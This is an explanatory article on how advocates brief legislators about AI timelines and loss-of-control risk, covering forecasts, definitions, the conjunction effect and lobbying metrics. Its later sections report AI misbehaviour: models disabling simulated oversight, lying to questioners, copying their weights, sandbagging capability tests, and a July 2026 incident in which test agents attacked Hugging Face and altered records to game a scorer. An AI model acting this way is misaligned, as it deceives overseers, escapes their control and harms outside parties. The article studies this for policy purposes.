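- The length of coding tasks that AI could do grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of a graph they had published, which contained an error.

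Averaging over its individual predictions would have given 75%, but the paper uses a less flattering figure because nearly half the predictions concerned computing power.

The AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90% in August 2026. Part of that rise may come from dropping older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The team also conceded that China had not brought its AI companies together in a national effort, as it does in the scenario in mid-2026. Its largest error was to overestimate how much the public would care about AI, at least on the survey it had chosen as a measure. This error matters to campaigners who use the scenario because it means that the political reaction lagged further behind the story than the technology did.

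### The panel that said 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the experts' median year for artificial general intelligence as 2050 and the superforecasters' as 2047. An advocate who says 2027 and an opponent who says 2050 are describing different things, so their views are not necessarily 23 years apart.

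The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The chance of it arriving by 2050 is therefore roughly half of 80%, or 40%, and the median without that assumption would be later. The panel's definition is also demanding. AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel must agree that it does.

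*AI 2027* starts its rapid advance at a much earlier point, when AI can do the coding. Kokotajlo and colleagues now use a milestone called Automated Coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for this was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Their medians for top-expert AI, which is much closer to the panel's definition, were about one and three years later, respectively. By their estimates, the choice of event explains only one to three years of the gap. The other 17 to 21 years reflect a real disagreement, largely about how soon AI that can program could do everything else.

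The choice of event matters far more to someone who expects the events to be decades apart. In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could fully automate every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the two events sound almost the same.

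Forecasters who agree about next year's test results can still have very different timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that some people expect a long wait because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI. High scores alone may not change their minds. The institute itself thinks its median expert has substantially underestimated recent progress on benchmarks, so an official shouldn't treat 2050 as a safe date to plan around.

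### Extending a trend

Advocates who don't want to rely on anyone's judgement often show a graph from METR, a research non-profit that tests how capable and dangerous AI systems are. METR measures a model's time horizon roughly as follows:

1. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them.
2. The model attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer for people.
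4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. GPT-5 reached 214 minutes in August 2025, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" when it tested the model in March 2026. The time needed to reach a longer horizon, if the trend continues, is:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

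A work-month is about 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167 ÷ 16), or about 3.4 doublings.

| Doubling time | Basis | Time needed | Date, counting from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 10 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | Kokotajlo's median estimate in April 2026 | 13.5 months | Spring 2027 |
| 7 months | METR's average for 2019–2025 | 24 months | Early 2028 |

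The choice of past years alone moves the date by more than a year. The starting point is also uncertain, because METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the true horizon was already 32 hours, every date in the table moves one doubling time earlier. METR published newer figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but did not consider them robust. An advocate who tells a committee to expect month-long tasks by spring 2027 is therefore making a forecast METR can't confirm until it has harder tests.

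The meaning of a time horizon is also easy to exaggerate. A model with a one-month horizon fails at half of the tasks that take a person a month, a failure rate few employers would accept from a person. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time at certain easily checked software tasks that take people years or decades. Its forecast for 90% reliability on the same kind of task is hours or days.

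The AI Futures Project now relies less on time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an automated coder. It prefers to estimate "coding uplift", or how many times faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo puts this at 2 in August 2026 and expects an automated coder at about 20. He thinks the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, so it would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

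The weak point here is the present value. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated 4. The same calculation gives spring 2030 if it starts from 1.04 and September 2027 if it starts from 4. A legislator shown any such graph should ask how its last point was measured.

### False alarms

If a campaign names a year and nothing happens, people may take the next warning less seriously. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect and have mostly studied it in weather warnings.

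LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but not salting on a freezing night brought a large penalty. Participants saw a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid, which sometimes recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost improved both decisions and compliance with the advice. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), a copy of the press release, reports 354 participants and describes the cry-wolf effect as moderate.

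Another experiment, *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found that flat recommendations to take precautions were less effective than probabilities, because their false certainty made them more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Forecasts that combined a probability with a recommendation kept most of the benefits of both. Explaining how the forecasters used the risk to decide on their advice did not seem to substitute for giving the probability.

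Outside the laboratory, the effect of false alarms differs by hazard. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, in *Crying Wolf* (1998), surveyed residents of the Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms had little effect on whether people evacuated. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms. One possible reason is that coastal residents can watch a hurricane come ashore somewhere else, while a tornado that never forms leaves nothing to see. If so, a failed timeline prediction should do less damage to an AI campaign when the public has seen near misses, such as the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026.

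The comparison with weather is limited. Participants in these experiments received feedback after each decision and could learn how reliable the warnings were. But a legislator may hear only two or three dates from an AI campaign in her whole career, and she will probably judge the campaign by the first.

Opponents may call a forecast wrong before its date arrives. In August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5, the White House AI adviser David Sacks declared that "doomer" predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong. The start of 2027 was still more than a year away, and progress sped up after his statement.

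### The "12 years" of climate policy

Climate campaigners have already tried using a deadline. In October 2018, the UN's climate panel reported that at the current rate, warming would likely reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, or 12 to 34 years later. Newspapers reported that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe, and school strikers and Extinction Rebellion took up the call for urgent action. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how the early end of the range came to be treated as the cutoff for avoiding catastrophe, while most climate scientists stayed silent.

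They warned that the public could turn cynical about climate science if disaster did not arrive by the deadline. Politicians under pressure could redefine the deadline to extend it, or buy time with risky measures such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. They also expected people who weren't already worried to find the message alarmist, which would make lasting agreement between parties harder. The article argues that these harms could happen but has no data on whether any did. Dierickx (2019), in *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?*, found their arguments rather conservative and pointed out that climate movements and negotiations already revolve around a temperature target.

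In 2017, seven prominent climate figures set a deadline that has since passed, writing in *Nature* that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising or even stayed level after 2020. When that year came, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked, "Now what?" Readers who had believed the *Nature* essay now had a reason to give up, while the rest had a reason to ignore the next deadline.

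Asayama and colleagues objected to presenting climate deadlines as cliff edges because they expected the effects of climate change to be mostly gradual. This objection applies less well to AI, because campaigners on existential risk believe there is a point after which people can't regain control. If the campaigners are right, a deadline exists, but nobody knows when it is, whereas climate scientists could at least measure how much the Earth had warmed.

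### The cost of waiting for a better date

Campaigners who name early dates can reasonably reply that a legislator who hears "some time this century" will deal with something else first. Climate policy again provides an example. Imperial College London's *Shifting the focus of climate-change strategies may benefit younger generations* describes research arguing that strategies aimed at the year 2100 could permit dangerous warming in the next few decades and leave later generations to remove the carbon.

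A warning can also be right to give even if it will probably turn out false. Suppose salting a town's roads costs $1,000 and an untreated frost costs $20,000. The town should salt whenever the chance of frost is above 5%, even though about 19 out of 20 alarms will be false on nights near that threshold. If a late response to AI would be far worse than an early one, the same reasoning favours acting well before the median date. But the council can accept the false alarms only if the forecaster gave the chance as 5% each time, rather than saying "it will freeze tonight" and being wrong on 19 nights out of 20.

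New laws also take time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it three years later, with many duties starting after that. A legislator whose bill would take three years to have any effect needs to know whether dangerous AI could plausibly arrive before then. She can't tell that from a median forecast of 2033 or 2050.

Nobody can tell how much the predicted date contributed to politicians' reaction to the September 2026 warnings. The Indian Express reports that in the week Jacob Coxon warned of extinction by the end of the decade, Senator Mark Kelly urged Washington to wake up and Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI. But AI agents had also recently hacked outside systems, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune had said in July that he was writing a bill on catastrophic risks.

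### A timeline that someone can check

Vague forecasts are hard to score even after their date has passed. *2025 in AI predictions* could only rate Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 as "mostly false", because AI was already better than people at some things and worse at others. The programmer Victor Taelin made a more specific prediction, that AI would prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could, and it was simply false.

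Companies make vague forecasts too. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for naming a date but says it should have defined the event more precisely and predicted some earlier steps. Using its own definition, Redwood put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

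A timeline statement that a legislator can check later would include:

- an event that an outsider could recognise
- the probability that it happens by each of at least two dates
- who made the estimate, and when
- whether the estimate assumes new laws or voluntary pauses
- something that should happen within about a year if the forecast is on track

In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 60% chance that an automated coder would exist by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The project's forecasts now assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. If Congress slows them down and 2035 passes without an automated coder, that won't make his forecast wrong. Advocates who quote it should explain this at the start.

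An outsider couldn't easily recognise Halstead's event, however, because only the company knows whether it would rather lose its engineers or its AI. A rule requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI would help. Kokotajlo's figures also imply an earlier sign, which is that AI should be making programmers at the leading companies about six times as fast by August 2027. If independent tests find a speedup closer to two times, the legislator will have good reason to doubt his date of 2028.

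## Explaining loss of control

A legislator who has heard a probability and a date may still wonder how software could kill people who are able to unplug it. Campaigners answer with analogies, imagined scenarios, laboratory tests and real incidents, and each of these supports only part of the explanation. In full, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems behave in ways their makers did not intend.
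2. They are capable enough to do great damage and to avoid correction.
3. People give them access to the computers, money or equipment they would need.
4. Attempts to stop them fail.
5. Everyone dies, or humanity permanently loses its say over the future.

The first three steps correspond to conditions in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries. The last two steps make the risk existential, and evidence for them is much harder to find.

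### What officials mean by the term

Officials use "loss of control" for events ranging from a coding tool ignoring instructions to human extinction. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, uses the term only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition referred to "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether a recovery at enormous cost would count. The new wording includes such cases. The report takes no position on how likely these scenarios are. Some experts find even extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

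The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the AI Act, uses a broader definition. It covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and doesn't require the loss to be lasting. But the code deals only with risks big enough to affect the EU market significantly.

*California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on the most powerful AI models, uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. Developers must report a loss of control to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law separately defines "catastrophic risk" to include a model evading the control of its developer or user, if that single incident would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion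 in property damage.

Whether an incident counts as loss of control can depend on how the term is defined. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI coding system that deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing. This was arguably a loss of control under the EU's definition, because the user couldn't reliably direct the system. It wasn't one under the international report's definition, because people easily regained control, and California's law would require the incident to be reported only if someone was hurt. A federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader than the EU's definition and would include any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which arguably covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200.

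Stix and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, worry that such loose usage will cause false alarms and make officials doubt the real threat. They propose three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. They put the lower boundary at about $1.4 billion in losses, adapted from a threshold the US government used for national-level events.
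- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Campaigners on existential risk mostly mean the strict kind of loss of control. But García Martínez advises advocates to cite the 2025 international report, a research consensus agreed in Singapore, and a speech in which Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic". These are good evidence that governments take the subject seriously, but a legislator could accept all of them and still find extinction far-fetched. Advocates who cite them should therefore say which degree of loss of control they mean.

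### Analogies

García Martínez recommends lines that legislators can remember and repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built." Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they train a neural network on data, and it develops abilities that nobody programmed. She also cites Amodei's remark that people may now understand about 3% of how these systems work.

The analogy explains why a company can't tell from the code what its model will do, so it supports the step about unintended behaviour. It doesn't show that people will lose control, since farmers kept cattle for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. One could reply that cattle can't outwit farmers and a superintelligence could outwit everyone, but the analogy provides no evidence for this claim about future capability.

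Like the aircraft comparison, comparisons with bridges and medicines are about who has to prove that a product is safe. An opponent can reply that safety standards in those industries are excessive or that AI is too different from them. García Martínez also warns that a meeting with a legislator may turn into a discussion of bridges. These comparisons don't explain how AI could kill everyone, since a collapsing bridge kills only the people on or under it.

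The choice of example can also affect which law seems natural. Engineers must show that a bridge is safe before the public crosses it, which suggests a safety check before a company releases a model. But a check at that stage can come too late to prevent harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked another company while OpenAI was testing them, and one of the models was unreleased. Medicines are a better comparison in this respect, because regulators generally have to approve a trial before the first volunteer takes an experimental drug.

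Some comparisons are grander, such as "God-like AI", a phrase popularised by the investor Ian Hogarth. Omaar objected to it in 2023, arguing that religious language conveys a story more than facts and gets in the way of good-faith work on the risks. In September 2026, the reporters Sanger and Volz described computer scientists who suggest thinking of AI as something like an alternative species. Unlike a bridge, a rival species can drive another to extinction. But using the comparison means assuming that AI will compete with people for things both need, which is much of what the advocate has to prove.

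### Scenarios and the conjunction effect

Only a scenario can cover all five steps. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* and Andrea Miotti's account of autonomous swarms overpowering governments show how the steps could fit together, but not how likely the steps are to happen.

Detailed scenarios are rarer than the amount of discussion suggests. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one official definition of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. Four of the 12 ended in extinction, and the rest in disasters such as blackouts, pandemics or war. Extinction may be overrepresented, because its cost is unusually easy to calculate. Omaar had already told the Senate forum in 2023 that policymakers needed clearer scenarios, citing researchers who could no longer tell which ones experts found most plausible.

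A campaigner who fills the gaps with vivid detail will encounter the conjunction effect, the tendency to judge a detailed story more probable than a simpler event that the story contains. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1982 with professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations that year. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although an invasion of Poland was only one of many possible causes of a break.

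The multiplication that makes the full *AI 2027* sequence unlikely also applies to the five steps at the start of this section. If each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Each step is likely, but the chance that all of them happen is one in three. A listener who agrees with each step may not notice this.

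Campaigners can reply that several routes lead to the same outcome. If two independent routes each have a 33% chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is:

1 − (1 − 0.33)² ≈ 0.55

But the routes must differ in more than their endings to add much to the total probability. If two stories share their first four steps and differ only in how people die, adding the second raises the total from 33% to 39%. So a campaigner who presents an engineered plague, a war and a collapse of the power grid as separate routes may have added much less to the total than it seems.

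The steps may also depend on one another. If nobody finds a reliable way to control advanced AI, both unintended behaviour and failed attempts to stop it become more likely. A sceptic who estimates each step on its own and multiplies the results ignores this. If five events are each 80% likely overall, the chance that all five happen can be anywhere from zero, if at least one always fails, to 80%, if they always happen together. The 33% figure is correct only if each 80% is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened.

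Stix and colleagues make a more general version of the argument that there are many routes to loss of control. They expect companies and governments to give AI more and more access, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which either wrong goals or an ordinary malfunction could trigger a loss of control. They think it highly likely that society will face such a threat at some point. Their argument doesn't depend on a single scenario, which makes it a good argument for preparing for loss of control. It is a weak argument for expecting extinction, because they give no probability and their definition of the threat includes disasters from which people recover.

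Vivid stories raise concern about AI, so advocates have a reason to keep using them. They can tell a story to show how the steps connect, say that they don't expect that exact sequence, and separately estimate how likely the outcome is.

### Laboratory tests

ControlAI's briefings in late 2024 and early 2025 drew on an Apollo Research paper by Alexander Meinke and colleagues, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). Scheming means pursuing a goal while hiding this from the people in charge. The researchers gave each model a goal, then let it discover that its developers intended something else. In tests of this kind described by Bengio and colleagues, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements when questioned. In at least one test, a model also copied to a new server what it had been led to treat as its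 own code and weights (the numbers that make up a model).

Critics call such tests contrived. The researchers wrote the goal, planted the information that conflicted with it and gave the model a means of escape. A model trained to follow instructions was arguably doing what the set-up prompted it to do. Defenders reply that car crash tests are contrived too, and that the purpose was to find out whether models could behave this way at all. That is a fair answer about capability, but the tests don't show how often models would do the same in ordinary use. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described the evidence as showing rudimentary behaviour in specific laboratory settings, where models usually failed in basic ways or the researchers caught them.

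The objection mostly doesn't apply to a simpler experiment in the same report. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game, always putting the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nobody had encouraged the agent to misbehave. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only as long as the coin didn't move. A legislator can understand this in a minute, and it shows how a system can end up with the wrong goal without anyone intending harm.

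Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes results harder to interpret. OpenAI's o3, for example, wrote in its working notes that a task might be a test of whether it would sabotage itself. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous skills when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Good behaviour in a test is therefore less reassuring than it was, and bad behaviour may be a reaction to an obviously artificial situation.

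These tests mainly concern unintended behaviour and the ability to hide it. To connect the results to extinction, an advocate still has to argue that systems would behave the same way outside the laboratory, with access to something dangerous, and that people would fail to stop them in time.

### The Hugging Face incident

The strongest evidence so far that the problem can extend beyond the laboratory comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, an online library of AI models.

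A mistake in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible, but they still looked for a way to get a passing score. METR concluded that they seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They also tried to alter the records of their actions, because they expected the scorer to check how they had reached their results. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. Agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. At least one concluded that the activity was malicious and refused to take part.

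The investigation has limits. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of its models. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get.

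The definitions disagree about whether this was a loss of control:

| Definition | Would the incident count? |
|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | No, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly |
| EU code of practice | Arguably, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its models |
| SB 53, loss of control | No, unless it caused a death or injury |
| SB 53, deception of the developer | Perhaps, if the attempts to alter records showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
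| Strict loss of control | No |

People who warn of extinction often described the incident in terms of what the AI wanted. In *How AI Could Kill Us All*, an article in *The Nation*, Klare (2026) used it to argue that superintelligent AI would have "its own aspirations and preferences" and owe people no loyalty. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who sits on AI and cybersecurity subcommittees, called it "a real warning sign".

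OpenAI used more technical language. It presented findings at Black Hat, a computer security conference, and called the unreleased model a "highly-persistent internal model". This term describes the behaviour as excessive persistence, which engineers might hope to reduce, without referring to motives.

The best-known sceptics mostly addressed the wider alarm. According to Sanger and Volz, David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, called Jacob Coxon's later warnings a media operation "designed to scare the public". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, blamed the cybersecurity industry for the new fears. Neither man disputed in these remarks that the attack happened. A commenter on the Planned Obsolescence post offered a more specific and less alarming explanation, that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task.

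METR's conclusion about motive fits this last reading better than Klare's. The agents were trying to get a passing score, which is hardly an aspiration of their own. But this gives sceptics little support, because the campaigners' argument, like Bostrom's paperclip story, doesn't depend on malice. Campaigners argue that a capable system with an ordinary goal will ignore limits that stand in its way, and hundreds of agents did so here. Advocates would explain the incident better if they didn't describe it as rebellion. García Martínez found that some people assume an AI must be conscious or evil to scheme, and Bengio and colleagues avoid the issue by defining deception only by a system's behaviour and its effects.

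The incident also weakens the charge that all such evidence is contrived. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the victim was a real company. Still, OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, included an unusually persistent model among them and unknowingly made the tasks impossible for many of them, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a customer-service chatbot would behave. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long periods, and the incident makes that part of their report out of date.

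The July incident gives almost no support to the steps about failed attempts to stop AI and about extinction. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR does not know. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents fought a shutdown. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says any full investigation of such an incident should establish, among other things, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training caused the behaviour. An advocate who says the incident proves AI will kill everyone is claiming to know already that the agents would have done something worse.

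Advocates need to take the same care with other incidents in 2026. Klare opens with a list of headlines, one of which reports that Anthropic's AI systems broke into computers at three organisations. That incident resembles the July attack, and both happened during testing. But other headlines on his list are about AI creating viruses not found in nature and telling scientists how to make biological weapons. These point to a different danger, that people will misuse AI that does what they ask. Misuse may be just as serious as loss of control, but it calls for different rules, and an advocate who presents the whole list as examples of loss of control is easy to correct.

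### Losing control without a takeover

Loss of control might involve no escape, attack or plot. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe such a process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The process could go like this:

1. Companies that let AI make decisions do better than those that wait for human approval, so others copy them.
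2. People who could have checked the decisions lose their jobs or their skills.
3. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies and on automated security forces, so they have less need to keep citizens content.
4. Citizens object, but switching the systems off would stop hospitals, banks and food deliveries.

Loss of control can be an existential risk even if nobody dies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* considers gradual emergence the most likely form, with models gaining influence over social and economic life. It also notes that policy circles often regard the subject as close to science fiction. Legislators who can't picture a machine uprising may find the gradual form easier to understand, since some of their constituents may already be unable to get a person to reconsider an automated decision.

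This version is harder to campaign on because it has no dramatic event or obvious culprit, and people rarely get angry at a trend. It also depends on several assumptions, above all that voters and courts would let the trend continue for years. People have handed many decisions to markets and bureaucracies and later taken some back through law. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because citizens would lose the economic and military importance that made governments listen to them. The main dispute is whether votes alone would protect people who had lost that importance.

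Official definitions also don't cover this scenario well. Bengio and colleagues call it "passive" loss of control and exclude it from their main discussion, while Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment as too uncertain. California's threshold for catastrophic risk depends on a single incident, which this scenario may never involve. The EU's wording fits poorly too, because a company might be able to shut down any particular model at any time, even if the country could no longer manage with all of them shut down.

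## Briefing legislators and measuring the result

ControlAI's lobbying is easier to examine than most, because its staff and supporters have published both its methods and its numbers. In Britain the group works in five stages:

1. An adviser writes to a legislator with whom the group has no connection, and keeps writing if she doesn't answer.
2. If she agrees to meet, usually two advisers brief her for about 45 minutes.
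3. They ask her to sign the campaign's statement.
4. She states her concern publicly, in her own words.
5. She acts in parliament, for example by speaking in a debate or proposing a law.

García Martínez at first looked for parliamentarians who had already shown an interest in AI, but this was slow and reached few people. Writing to strangers worked better than she expected, she thinks because parliamentarians have so few staff. An MP typically employs three to five people, most of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords employ nobody. She followed up relentlessly and says nobody got angry. She tried to end each meeting by asking which colleague might also be interested.

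The text that legislators sign is milder than the group's own position. lgonza and a co-author reproduce it in an assessment of the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum. The signers note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing extinction risk a global priority. They themselves say only that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and they ask the British government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. A legislator can therefore sign without saying that she fears extinction, and a Labour MP who signs is not departing from the party's 2024 manifesto.

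ControlAI's web page *Superintelligent AI* now asks for a prohibition, so not everyone who signed the statement should be counted as a supporter of a ban. A better count is the more than 70 MPs and peers who asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill against superintelligence, as reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government declined. ControlAI had drafted the bill for the Labour MP Alex Sobel, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

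### Inside the 45 minutes

García Martínez reads out the 2023 statement on extinction, then explains how AI works. She leaves stranger ideas, such as AI systems that scheme, until later because people who explain things badly usually give one step of background when the listener needs two or more. She replaces terms such as "AGI" and "frontier systems" with plain descriptions.

García Martínez favours lines like "AI is grown, not built" over a detailed technical case because legislators can remember them more easily. A politician who signs must explain why to constituents and colleagues, and will be reluctant to speak if they can't remember the argument.

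Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a member of the House of Lords, gives a legislator's version of the argument in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He cites the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the director general of MI5 and the British government's AI Security Institute. His article relies on other people's authority, as the briefings do, although he may have chosen that approach himself.

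The advisers bring polls and press cuttings as evidence that voters care. In a YouGov poll conducted with ControlAI, 79% of British respondents supported creating an AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. Like other polls on AI rules, this one doesn't show that people would vote on the issue. Legislators usually ask to keep the cuttings when García Martínez takes them out.

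She keeps about 80% of the pitch the same and uses the rest to try new arguments. She tests these first on staffers, who ask more questions than legislators do and say plainly what doesn't work. During a briefing, she watches for when a legislator writes something down, which shows what holds attention but not necessarily what persuades. Legislators are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so she judges success by what they do, such as signing, introducing a colleague or hosting an event.

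### What the briefers heard

Around 80–85% of the parliamentarians García Martínez met knew AI mainly from occasional use of tools such as ChatGPT, for instance to help with a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She jokes that a robot doing a backflip conveys more than any polished pitch. These meetings ended in May 2025, so legislators who now use AI agents to write their software, or who have read about the attack on Hugging Face, may see AI differently. Many she met said technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and they welcomed the chance to ask basic questions about its risks.

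One parliamentarian assumed that if a company were developing something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always work perfectly. A specific case would probably be more convincing, such as OpenAI's board dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023. He was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board didn't cite a dangerous project as its reason, but the episode shows how quickly employees and investors can overturn a board's decision.

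Other parliamentarians were defeatist. They asked how governments could manage something as powerful as advanced AI when they can't even get videos of suicides off the internet. García Martínez answers that this is why they should act now, before companies release a technology that nobody can uninvent. Her answer makes the problem seem more urgent but doesn't make a solution more believable, and fear-appeal research suggests that frightened people need both. She could add an example of governments succeeding, such as the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. An informed listener would reply that those chemicals had substitutes and few military uses, but discussing those differences would be more useful than debating whether politics is hopeless.

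### Counting the supporters

| Country and period | People met | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, late 2024 to mid-May 2025 | More than 70 parliamentarians, plus eight meetings with staff only | About 1 in 3 signed |
| Britain, December 2024 to 5 May 2026 | More than 160 meetings | 125 signatures in all; about 48.5% of those who were not yet supporters signed after a meeting |
| Canada, about nine months to spring 2026 | 100 lawmakers, met by one employee | Several hearings on superintelligence |
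| United States, about nine months to spring 2026 | 18 members of Congress, and staff at more than 90 congressional offices | A draft bill that ControlAI has shared with offices of both parties |

Some of the group's summaries are less informative than these figures. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* claims that the group briefed more than 200 parliamentarians but doesn't break that number down by country. Its page about the United States says it has briefed over 100 "members of Congress and staff", which a hurried reader could mistake for 100 members. By lgonza and their co-author's count, staff greatly outnumbered members. Staff can't vote on legislation, though they often matter more than outsiders expect.

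Of the 125 British signers, 93 sit at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The other 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and cannot vote on Westminster bills. ControlAI also says it "sparked" two debates on superintelligence in the Lords.

The rise in the British rate from one in three to almost one in two doesn't show that the briefings became much more persuasive, because the two rates measure different things. The later one excludes politicians who already supported the campaign when the meeting began and those who signed without a meeting. García Martínez doesn't say how she treated such people.

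The reported success rate depends on which people and signatures are counted. Suppose the group holds 100 meetings, 20 of them with existing supporters, and 39 of the other 80 people sign. It could report that 39% of meetings produced a new signature, that 49% of people who weren't already supporters signed, or that 59% of the people it met support the campaign. All three would be true. But dividing all 125 signatures by 160 meetings gives a meaningless 78%, because some signers never had a meeting.

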